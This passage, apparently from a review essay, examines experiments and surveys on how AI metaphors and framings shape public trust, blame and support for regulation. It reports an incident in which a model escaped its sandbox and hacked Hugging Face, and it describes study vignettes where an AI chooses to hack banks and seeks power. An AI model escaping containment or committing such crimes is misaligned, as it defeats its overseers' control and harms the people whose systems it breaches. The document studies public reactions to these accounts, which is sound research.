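Agreement with the questions on losing control dropped in every group, probably because the first set made mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second set made starker ones. It dropped by 0.14 points among people who read about dangers, 0.35 among those who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Since Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, the danger packet seems to have kept fear of losing control higher than it would otherwise have been, even though measured fear did not rise. The subject of a text mattered more than its wording, as reading about language models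 instead of recommendation systems made a difference of 0.37 points, while human-like instead of plain wording made a difference of about 0.03.

The null result for wording is strong evidence against large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones. For five-point scales, Hou and colleagues calculated their Bayes factors assuming a typical effect of half a point. Even the danger packet did not move any of these measures that far. When they halved the assumed effect as a check, much of the evidence became inconclusive. The number of comparisons favouring "no effect" fell from 17 to 5 out of 26 (13 for each technology), although none came to favour an effect.

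For loss of control, the published averages and *p* values imply that the pooled effect of wording lies between roughly −0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, allowing for the margin of error. That range includes both zero and the averages of 0.04 and 0.11 that the 2019 meta-analysis found for metaphorical words and for metaphorical frames in general. Human-like wording about AI may therefore have the same slight effect as metaphors on other subjects, and there is no sign that it differs from them.

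Each participant read one packet and answered straight away, so the experiment can't show the effect of years of headlines. The sample was American, fairly young and more Democratic than Republican. All participants answered the same questions, some of which referred to AI systems that "act" in ways nobody fully understands, and this wording could have weakened any contrast between the packets. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for regulation, which would matter most to someone campaigning for a bill.

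Hou and colleagues asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, to see whether readers pick up the language they read. People who had read about dangers used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard. There was no clear difference between the human-like and plain packets.

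### Trust, and the word "teammate"

If human-like wording makes a system seem more capable, people might trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this by writing a human-like and a plain pitch for each of 16 invented products, including drones, legal advisers and personal assistants. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, repeatedly chose between two products of the same type, one described each way. When choosing which they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times (49 per cent), a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = .14).

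There were exceptions. People leaned towards the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. Human-like wording helped a legal adviser called JurisDecide and hurt one called Judy. Only one age group, people aged 61 to 65, strongly preferred it. With so many products, age groups and types of wording to compare, a few such results will appear by chance. The preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants is the most likely to be real, because it appeared in two separate rounds with different kinds of human-like wording, though it was only just statistically significant in each.

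The participants' comments suggest that plain wording does not always help people reason correctly. In the plain pitch for an email assistant, Inie and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant said they would trust the assistant with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal adviser because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the pitch had only left the term out. Inie and colleagues regard the plain descriptions as more accurate, yet they gave these readers a false belief that the human-like versions would not have.

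Hou and colleagues cite a related study by Dorsch and Deroy (2025), who examined whether calling the AI in a car "trustworthy" or "reliable" changes how people judge it. "Trustworthy" fits people better than instruments, while "reliable" fits both equally well. Overall, the choice of label did not affect people's judgements.

The word "teammate" is a stronger hint of agency than a verb, because it presents the system as a colleague. In *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson asked 505 American students to imagine that an AI had joined their team, describing it to half of them as a "tool" and to the other half as a "teammate". The "teammate" group credited the AI with more agency, meaning an ability to plan and pursue goals, and with more conscious experience.

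The label "teammate" had much less effect on students' willingness to work with the AI than on how much agency they saw in it. According to the researchers' analysis, the label affected willingness in two opposing ways. Students who saw more agency in the AI expected it to be more useful and easier to deal with, which raised the ratings by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. But the label also directly lowered the ratings by 0.27 to 0.42 points. On two of the three measures of acceptance, it had no significant overall relationship with the ratings. The split between the two effects is less certain than the effect on perceived agency, because the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not students' beliefs about the AI's mind. They suggest that "teammate" may make people worry about their jobs, but did not test this.

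In an earlier experiment with 485 students, the same researchers compared "teammate" with "support" and introduced the newcomer as either an AI or a person. Calling an AI a "teammate" raised students' ratings of its agency from 4.35 to 4.68 on the seven-point scale, just short of significance (*p* = .062), while the label made no difference for a person. This gives some support to the idea that people are more open to suggestion about AI because they are less sure what it is.

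Video has a similar effect. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people watched a short film about language models. Those who saw the models presented as companions attributed a wider range of mental capacities to them than those who saw them presented as machines or tools. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI that was either a tool or a teammate, and found that those who perceived it as a teammate felt more team cohesion. But perceiving an AI as a teammate is different from reading that it is one, since people who already feel at ease with a system may be readier to see it as a colleague.

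One result suggests that a label can also affect how well people work. Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, found that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when they understood that the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot, according to ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026). The errors were in the document whether or not readers found them, so the employee label made people worse at the task. A manager could reasonably take "AI employee" to mean a more capable product than a chatbot and check its work less for that reason, so the effect may not come merely from the label sounding human.

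### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame usually give people a short story about a harm and ask who was responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant only gave the driver information, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and did not steer or brake. The stories varied in whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed. Participants then rated their agreement that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

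When the car crashed, participants rated the AI 47 points more responsible if it had been active than if it had not, and the driver 28 points less responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher and the driver's 43 points lower. Yet in every version, the same participants firmly agreed that the assistant was a tool. They held the AI no more responsible when it used a voice than when it used vibration, so sounding human does not seem to have raised its rating.

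The published differences imply that the AI's average responsibility rating after a crash was at most about 4, near the middle of the scale, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people blamed it. An active assistant mostly made people less sure that it was *not* responsible. They were much more willing to credit it for avoiding a crash.

A follow-up with 194 people used the same crash story, but with a warning device that did not use AI. The device's responsibility rating did not rise when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. There is good evidence that the AI assistant took on responsibility and the plain device did not, because the assistant's rating rose by 47 points and the device's fell by 14. The evidence that only the AI reduced the driver's responsibility is weaker. The driver's rating fell by 17 points with the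 plain device and 28 with the AI, and the margins of error overlap.

These participants accepted the tool metaphor but did not consistently conclude that only people were responsible. A politician who persuades voters that AI is a tool may therefore not convince them that only people should be held responsible for what it does.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the second, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI chooses to hack banks. In the third, the AI decides by itself to seek influence, reasons that money would help, and hacks the banks to get it. People rated each party's blame from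 0 to 100.

| Who decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the crime | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the crime | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the crime | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of how far each party caused the loss followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado explain the results by autonomy, arguing that people hold the AI more responsible when it acts more freely. But the user is a criminal in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second, which alone would lower the blame on the user. The AI is also much more autonomous in the third version, where it even desires power, yet blame hardly changed. Blame seems to depend on who chose to break the law, and the AI had already made that choice in the second version.

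Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A person who chose to hack banks after a vague instruction received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. When the instruction specified hacking, the person received 87 points and the AI 47. People apparently accept following orders as a partial excuse for an AI but not for a person.

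In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. People held the developer highly responsible for the loss. Adding the developer reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but barely changed what they assigned to the AI. So people can blame the AI without excusing the developer, at least when they know what the developer did. News reports that leave the developer out may have a different effect.

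These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording, because the events also differed. A Vanderbilt University study, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, kept the events the same. In its scenario, an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong medical advice, and the user lost money. The adviser was a person, an AI described in humanised language, or an AI described in mechanical language. The two descriptions of the AI produced no significant differences, but people blamed the human adviser less than the AI and trusted them more.

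That is the opposite of what Carro and Lagnado found, but the cases are quite different. One involves bad advice, which people may forgive in a human adviser as an honest mistake, and the other involves a deliberate crime. In their review of earlier work, Carro and Lagnado list studies with conflicting results, including two in which people blamed automated cars more than the humans involved and one in which they blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision.

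Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, did find that the way an AI was described affected how much people blamed it. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had committed a moral violation, such as putting high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Some read only that a university had developed the AI. Others read that it was called Tay, was a tall man of 30, liked coffee and hiking, and had a dog. People who read this biography attributed more mind to the AI (3.03 versus 2.31 on a seven-point scale) and blamed it more. The two versions also differed in grammar, much like the packets in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Tay "determined" the order of vaccination, while the nameless program "was used to determine" it. Since such grammar had little effect on its own, the biography probably explains the result.

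### Does it matter more what AI does than what it is called?

Most of these results would be consistent if changing the words used for the same system has little effect, while changing what the system is said to be or do has a large one. For example, "the model is used to write the report" and "the model writes the report" mean much the same thing. But "the user ordered the hacking" and "the AI chose the hacking" describe different events, which people ought to judge differently.

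Another possible explanation is that judgements of a single case are easier to influence, whatever the researcher changes. The experiments on wording mostly asked for general views of AI, which people have formed over years. The experiments on blame asked about a case that people had read a minute earlier and knew nothing else about. To tell the two explanations apart, we need results for all four combinations of what the researcher changes and what people judge.

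| What differed | Effect on general views of AI | Effect on judgements of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Matched packets: almost none | Humanised or mechanical adviser: none detected |
| Reported facts | Danger packet: large on two topics | Who chose the hacking: large |

The pattern in the table favours the first explanation. In both columns, people responded to the facts they were given, but not to changes in wording. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) adds a result to the lower row. Its experiments, with 2,702 people, varied claims about what an AI system is like, rather than the name for it, by describing AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither. Describing AI as autonomous raised the sense of threat more than describing it as sentient, but sentience changed people's reactions more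 on average.

The upper right cell has the weakest evidence because it relies on a single non-significant result. Joo's result would belong in the same cell if a biography counts as mere wording, and it is in the opposite direction.

Several results show that wording and facts are hard to separate. Longin and colleagues changed little in their crash story except whether the device used AI, and the responsibility ratings changed a great deal. This was more than a change of label, because a device with AI is a different machine from one without, and a reader may infer that it can judge a situation and could have judged this one better. "Teammate" and "AI employee" also suggest facts, such as that the system works without supervision or that somebody has decided it can be trusted with a job. Even the mention of Tay's dog is, on its face, information, though it is absurd.

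A better version of the distinction is that wording matters when readers treat it as information about the system. This fits more of the evidence, including the readers who concluded that "automatic pattern matching" was not AI. It is also harder to test, because researchers have to measure what readers inferred as well as what they read. Otherwise, anyone could explain a surprising result by saying that readers must have learned something from the wording.

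Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment is the hardest case for either version. They retold the story of the hacked banks but split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The crime and the user's innocent instruction stayed the same, yet blame on the user fell from 50 points to 28, and their rating as a cause of the loss fell from 51 to 25. If the description caused this drop, the effect is much larger than any other in this field. There are two reasons to doubt that it did. The researchers compared people recruited for different experiments, whose average ages were about 38 and 45, rather than randomly assigning participants to the two versions of the story. Participants also had three parties to rate instead of two, and people tend to give each party less responsibility when there are more of them.

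None of these experiments varied wording and facts together. A researcher could write each of the first two bank stories in both tool language and agent language, then randomly assign readers to one of the four versions. If the distinction is right, blame should depend on who chose the hacking and hardly at all on whether the AI "hacked the accounts" or "was used to hack the accounts". The wording could well matter less in the story where the user orders the crime, because readers already know whom to blame. In the story where the user only asks for money, "was used to" may suggest that the user knew more than the story says.

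## Experiments on threat and race frames and support for AI regulation

People who blame an AI system for a harm may still disagree about what a government should do. Researchers who have asked about policy mostly compare the effects of texts presenting AI as a threat or as a benefit, or vary what people read about a race with China.

### Pandora's box without the box

Communication researchers use "Pandora's box" for messages that present a technology as out of control and heading for disaster, and "social progress" for the opposite. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested both in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read that, according to some, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another read that it "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems".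 A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. All respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4.

The average was 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the warning, a small but significant difference (*d* = 0.17). People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, and people who read neither averaged 2.50. Neither sentence alone differed significantly from no sentence, but that is weak evidence that they had no effect. Each moved the average by 0.09 points, or about 0.1 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 that the 2019 meta-analysis found for political metaphors. With fewer than 500 people in most groups, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

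Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures of an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, of two friendly robots, or of the murderous machines in the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the household assistants with the progress sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the warning. That gap is nearly three times the effect of the sentences alone, but it probably overstates what a matching picture adds because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups.

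Participants in this experiment read a plain warning that didn't mention "Pandora's box" or a lid that cannot be closed again, so the result doesn't show how the metaphor would have affected responses. The score is also a poor measure of support for regulation, because someone can want AI to be both developed and regulated. In an earlier experiment with students, Obozintsev used articles built on the same two frames and found that neither changed opinions about AI, although an article combining the two produced stronger positive emotions.

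### Longer warnings, and fear against hope

In May 2024, researchers surveyed roughly 3,000 Americans and tested a stronger treatment than a single sentence. Some respondents read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but described errors, surveillance and lost skills. A control group read only a definition of AI.

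On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised the importance they attached to federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article improved expectations by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation. These comparisons are flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The groups that read articles therefore contained fewer impatient people, who may have different opinions.

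In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger that something will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Three groups read articles explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article described only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a mixed article moved from fear to hope.

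The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that hope works better, which is how the study is usually summarized. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

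Johanna's analysis suggests why the hope article produced about as much support for regulation as the fear article, even though it frightened people less. Readers found the hope article more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. Both beliefs were associated with more support for an agency, as was fear. These are correlations, because the experiment could not randomly assign beliefs. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

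All participants, including the control group, said whether they thought a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines and medical devices. Because everyone got the same comparison, the experiment can't show whether it changes anyone's mind.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Critics of existential warnings worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the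 manner of *The New York Times*.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms came from the second experiment, in which ratings of how serious the harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .051). In the third and largest experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

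This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers. It is weaker evidence about distraction in politics, because a survey respondent can report being very worried about every risk, while legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policy in their second experiment, but the main text of their article covers only the risk ratings.

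In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

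This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. If the jobs messages persuaded 20 people in a hundred to sign a petition and the existential messages persuaded 15, existential risk would still rank last. It would also rank last if no message persuaded anybody. The test had no control group and no question about a policy. Trippenbach and colleagues present the ranking as a guide to mobilising the public, but their own focus groups give reason to doubt that the top-ranked jobs messages would do that. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

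Existential risk may also have scored low because people had no example to think of. Researchers have found that examples matter for other AI harms. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia short stories about harms such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and a chemical weapon designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented. The researchers did not measure support for any policy.

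Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The July script supported its warning about catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced those statements with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" and hacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

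This is the closest thing to a test of the escape metaphor, but it is a weak one. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary gives no sample size or scores. The August script also argued that AI was dehumanising, where the other script argued that it made people dumber, and it admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Most importantly, the escape story was news of a real event. Engagious attributes the change to that, which is a more likely explanation than the metaphor, because someone who doubts that a model could attack another company has good reason to reconsider on learning that one did. The result also suggests that the October 2025 ranking may be out of date, since those participants judged existential risk before there was such a story.

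### The race with China

Unlike a threat frame, a race frame usually serves as an argument against regulation, because a race has one winner and a runner who slows down loses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how companies and politicians use this reasoning. For example, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China.

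Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some of their American participants read a short news article with one of three messages. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

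Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 per cent according to the researchers, but did not significantly change support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war and changed neither answer, so the warning itself is hard to credit for the Musk article's effect. With three messages and two questions, there were six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison being significant at the usual threshold would be about one in four.

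The experiment tested messages about the race but not the race metaphor itself, because every participant, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believe "an AI arms race is beginning". The questions also used the metaphor, referring to investment to make sure that the United States "doesn't fall behind". Testing the metaphor would require a group that read about the same American and Chinese spending without it.

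Recent surveys show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but not that they would accept weaker safety rules to achieve this. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10, and 72 per cent rated it at least 6. RAND concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. But the questions were about leadership, which respondents could value without seeing AI as a race or wanting weaker safety rules.

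A survey by Pew Research Center (2026) in June of that year found a party divide, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats calling it important for the United States to be the leader. Among all adults, Pew Research Center put the share who considered it extremely or very important at 43 per cent. (This doesn't mean that enthusiasm has fallen since RAND's survey, because the questions and scales differed.)

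Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Voters can therefore accept that there is a race and still support stricter rules. These surveys did not vary the wording, so an experiment would be needed to test whether hearing the word "race" reduces that support.

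### Why more worry brings little more support

The 2024 risk article changed people's expectations of AI nearly four times as much as it changed their views on regulation. In Johanna's study, the article that frightened people most raised support for an agency no more than the others did. The same gap between beliefs and attitudes appeared in the 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors.

There is nothing irrational about this. A rule is worth having if it prevents enough harm to justify its cost, which a simple formula expresses:

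$$V = (p_0 - p_1)\,L - C$$

Here *V* is the value of the rule, *p*₀ is the chance of a disaster without it, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is how bad the disaster would be, and *C* is the cost of the rule. Suppose a voter thinks the chance of disaster is 10 per cent without the rule and 6 per cent with it, so the rule removes 4 percentage points of risk. If the voter reads a frightening article and comes to believe the true figures are 20 and 16 per cent, the voter is much more worried, but the rule still removes 4 points. If a hopeful article instead leaves the first figure at 10 per cent and lowers the second to 3, the rule removes 7 points, and the voter has a better reason to support it without being more afraid.

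People don't consciously do this calculation, but it helps explain several of the results. The hope article said that efforts to reduce the danger could succeed, which lowers *p*₁. A pause is different because readers who believe that safety work is going well have less reason to want one, and in Johanna's data hopeful feelings went with less support for a pause. The formula also shows how a frightening metaphor could reduce support for regulation. If AI is a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle, the chance of disaster is high with or without a rule.

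*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of a survey about European Union rules, found that people's support for legal requirements depended largely on whether they thought current regulation was adequate. This is partly circular, since thinking the current rules are too weak is nearly the same as wanting stronger ones. Still, it identifies a belief that a warning about AI may not change.

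Support may also be high before anyone reads a warning. In its first round, Engagious found that participants backed six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. They may have had other reasons, such as present harms or distrust of the companies, and a message cannot win over people who already agree. Participants' remaining doubts were often about whether regulation would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy, while some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules.

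### Separating the metaphor from the message

Almost all these experiments changed several things at once. A text that presents AI as a threat gives different facts and arouses different emotions from one that presents it as a benefit. If it also contains a metaphor, nobody can tell how much the metaphor contributed to the result.

| Experiment | Did the facts differ? | Did the metaphor differ? | What people judged |
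|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Yes | No, both texts were plain | Developing, funding or banning AI |
| Articles on benefits or risks, 2024 | Yes | Not separately | Federal regulation, among others |
| Johanna | Yes, on what might reduce the risk | Not separately | A federal agency, a pause |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Yes | Not separately | Which message was most compelling |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Yes | No, everyone read "arms race" | Military investment, cooperation |
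| Engagious | Yes | Yes | Reactions to a script |

The same problem affects a large project to find useful metaphors for AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. The institute tested these and other messages in surveys of 7,867 American adults. According to the institute, the amplifying metaphor helped people understand that AI is not inherently objective, and the echo metaphor, when combined with a point about social power, helped them see that AI can cause harm. The surveys also asked about policies such as independent audits of training data, but the institute's recommendations report no gain in policy support from either metaphor.

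The full texts appear in FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). One begins with the claim that AI "can amplify bias in society", then explains that AI can't recognise or correct biased data, that biased data lead to biased results, and that people who act on those results can do real harm. The institute compared people who read this with people who read nothing. Readers who learned that AI can be biased may have learned it from the explanation, which would be just as informative if "amplify" became "increase". The comparison therefore tests the text as a whole, which is enough for an advocate who only wants a paragraph that works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the metaphor.

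No known experiment has tested the word "escape" itself by giving people the same account of an incident with and without it. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Everyone would read the same report of a model that reached the internet during a test and gained access to another company's systems, except for one sentence:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Escape | The model escaped from its test environment. |
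| Leak | The model leaked out of its test environment. |
| Plain | The model connected to systems outside its test environment. |
| Plain but alarming | Alarmingly, the model connected to systems outside its test environment. |

The leak version is included because it also describes something getting out, but it suggests a badly made container rather than a determined captive. The alarming version addresses an objection that Thibodeau and Boroditsky raised about crime metaphors, that replacing a metaphor with a neutral word also makes the problem sound less severe. Researchers would have to check beforehand that its wording sounds as serious as "escaped".

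After reading, people would say whether they thought the model wanted to get out, whether it was still at large and how worried they were. They would then rate several policies, including a compulsory kill switch and fines for developers who set up tests carelessly. If "escaped" affects people through what it implies about the model, its readers should be more likely to think that the model wanted to get out and should favour the kill switch over the fines, while readers of "leaked" should lean towards the fines. If the word only sounds frightening, the alarming version should have the same effect, and support should rise about equally for both policies.

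Half the readers in each group should also learn that staff had left the connection open by mistake. If people rely on a metaphor mainly when they lack information, the word "escaped" should have a smaller effect on these readers. A second questionnaire a few weeks later would test whether any effect lasted.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If "escaped" had an effect of 0.11, the average for political metaphors, the researchers would need about 1,300 people for each wording, or 5,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it against the plain version. Testing whether the fact about the open connection removes an effect of that size would take roughly four times as many people, about twice the number who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

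## Surveys and texts: which metaphors people use unprompted

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people to choose their own metaphors for AI, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the metaphor. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, asking, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" People completed the phrase "AI is like" in their own words and usually gave a reason. After discarding 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

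The answers were unprompted only in that nobody suggested a particular metaphor. People who would normally describe AI literally still had to think of one.

### Twenty groups of answers

A language model first turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, in which answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then gathered neighbouring answers into 50 clusters and left about a fifth of the answers out. The researchers merged the clusters by discussion until 20 groups remained. For example, they put "stringing together ideas" and "a chef combining ingredients" together as "synthesizer". Finally, they added any leftover answer that was close enough to the centre of a group, which brought the share of grouped answers to 90 per cent. The eleven largest groups were these:

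| Group | Share of answers | From an answer in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "the engine on a car" |
| Brain | 10% | "an external brain you can access" |
| Search engine | 9% | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | "a good to average personal assistant" |
| Robot | 8% | "robot that tries to think" |
| Computer | 7% | "a computer actively thinking" |
| Library | 5% | "a librarian that can recite information" |
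| Future shaper | 5% | "a runaway train" |
| Genie | 4% | "the genie in the bottle in Aladdin" |
| Mirror | 4% | "a distorted mirror" |
| Child | 4% | "a child that needs to learn" |

Cheng and colleagues' figures allow a rough count of tools and agents, though they did not divide the groups this way themselves. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries make up just under a third of all answers. Assistants, robots, genies, children, teachers, animals, gods and thieves make up about 30 per cent. Neither picture of AI dominated, and the count depends on whether the brain is classed as a tool or an agent. One pupil quoted in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* compared AI to a brain "because it collects data and makes it meaningful", a description that could equally fit a tool such as a calculator.

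The agents in this count are also mostly obedient. An assistant acts for someone else, which is closer to the legal meaning of "agent" than to Harari's knife that decides by itself. The participant who chose Aladdin's genie said the genie does what it is told, whatever the consequences.

None of the eleven largest groups is about confinement or escape. This is weak evidence of how common that metaphor is today, because respondents were asked how AI works, not what it might do, and the survey ended two years before "escape" appeared in headlines.

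The group names can also be misleading. The "library" group includes a librarian, who is a person, and the "computer" group includes an answer comparing AI to a substitute teacher. The "folklore" group includes both a fairy godmother and the Antichrist, and makes up about 1 per cent of answers.

### Scoring the answers

To measure how human-like a metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to predict which pronoun would replace "AI" in the sentence:

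$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

"He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" gets a score above zero and counts as human-like. The score reflects how people talk about teachers, so it can't be used to tell whether the person who gave the answer thinks AI has a mind.

The researchers also scored each answer for warmth and competence, two qualities that psychologists use to describe first impressions of people. For each quality, they averaged the embeddings of related words, such as those for friendliness, subtracted the average for their opposites, and measured how closely each answer's embedding aligned with the result. The method correctly scored "a wise old friend" as warm and competent, but it also gave a warm score to an answer comparing AI to a dog that can be gentle but "may suddenly bite". That answer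 was a warning, and the method apparently picked up the gentle words.

The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the survey and average warmth rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent, all relative to their starting levels. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The decline in computer metaphors was the steadiest trend (a correlation of −.92 with time). Fortune (2025) quoted Angela Lee, one of the researchers, as saying that people "are changing how they think about these complex systems".

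Participants may have changed only how they talk. Companies were selling chatbots as assistants throughout this period, and someone can pick up the word without believing anything new. The survey also questioned different people each month, and the share of white participants fell from more than 70 per cent in late summer 2023 to just over 60 per cent the following spring. Non-white participants used more human-like metaphors, but the change in mix can't explain the whole trend. It could produce a 34 per cent rise by itself only if non-white participants were more than ten times as likely as white ones to use such metaphors.

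Groups that used more human-like metaphors for AI did not always trust it more. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. They were more likely to mention robots and genies, while men were more likely to mention teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors than white participants and trusted AI more.

Older participants (those over about 37) also trusted AI more and were more likely to call it a friend. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but people aged 55 or over made up only about 6 to 13 per cent of most monthly samples. They were 38.5 per cent of American adults in the census figures given in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). The survey therefore shows little about how retired people see AI.

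### Metaphors in policy documents, newspapers and research

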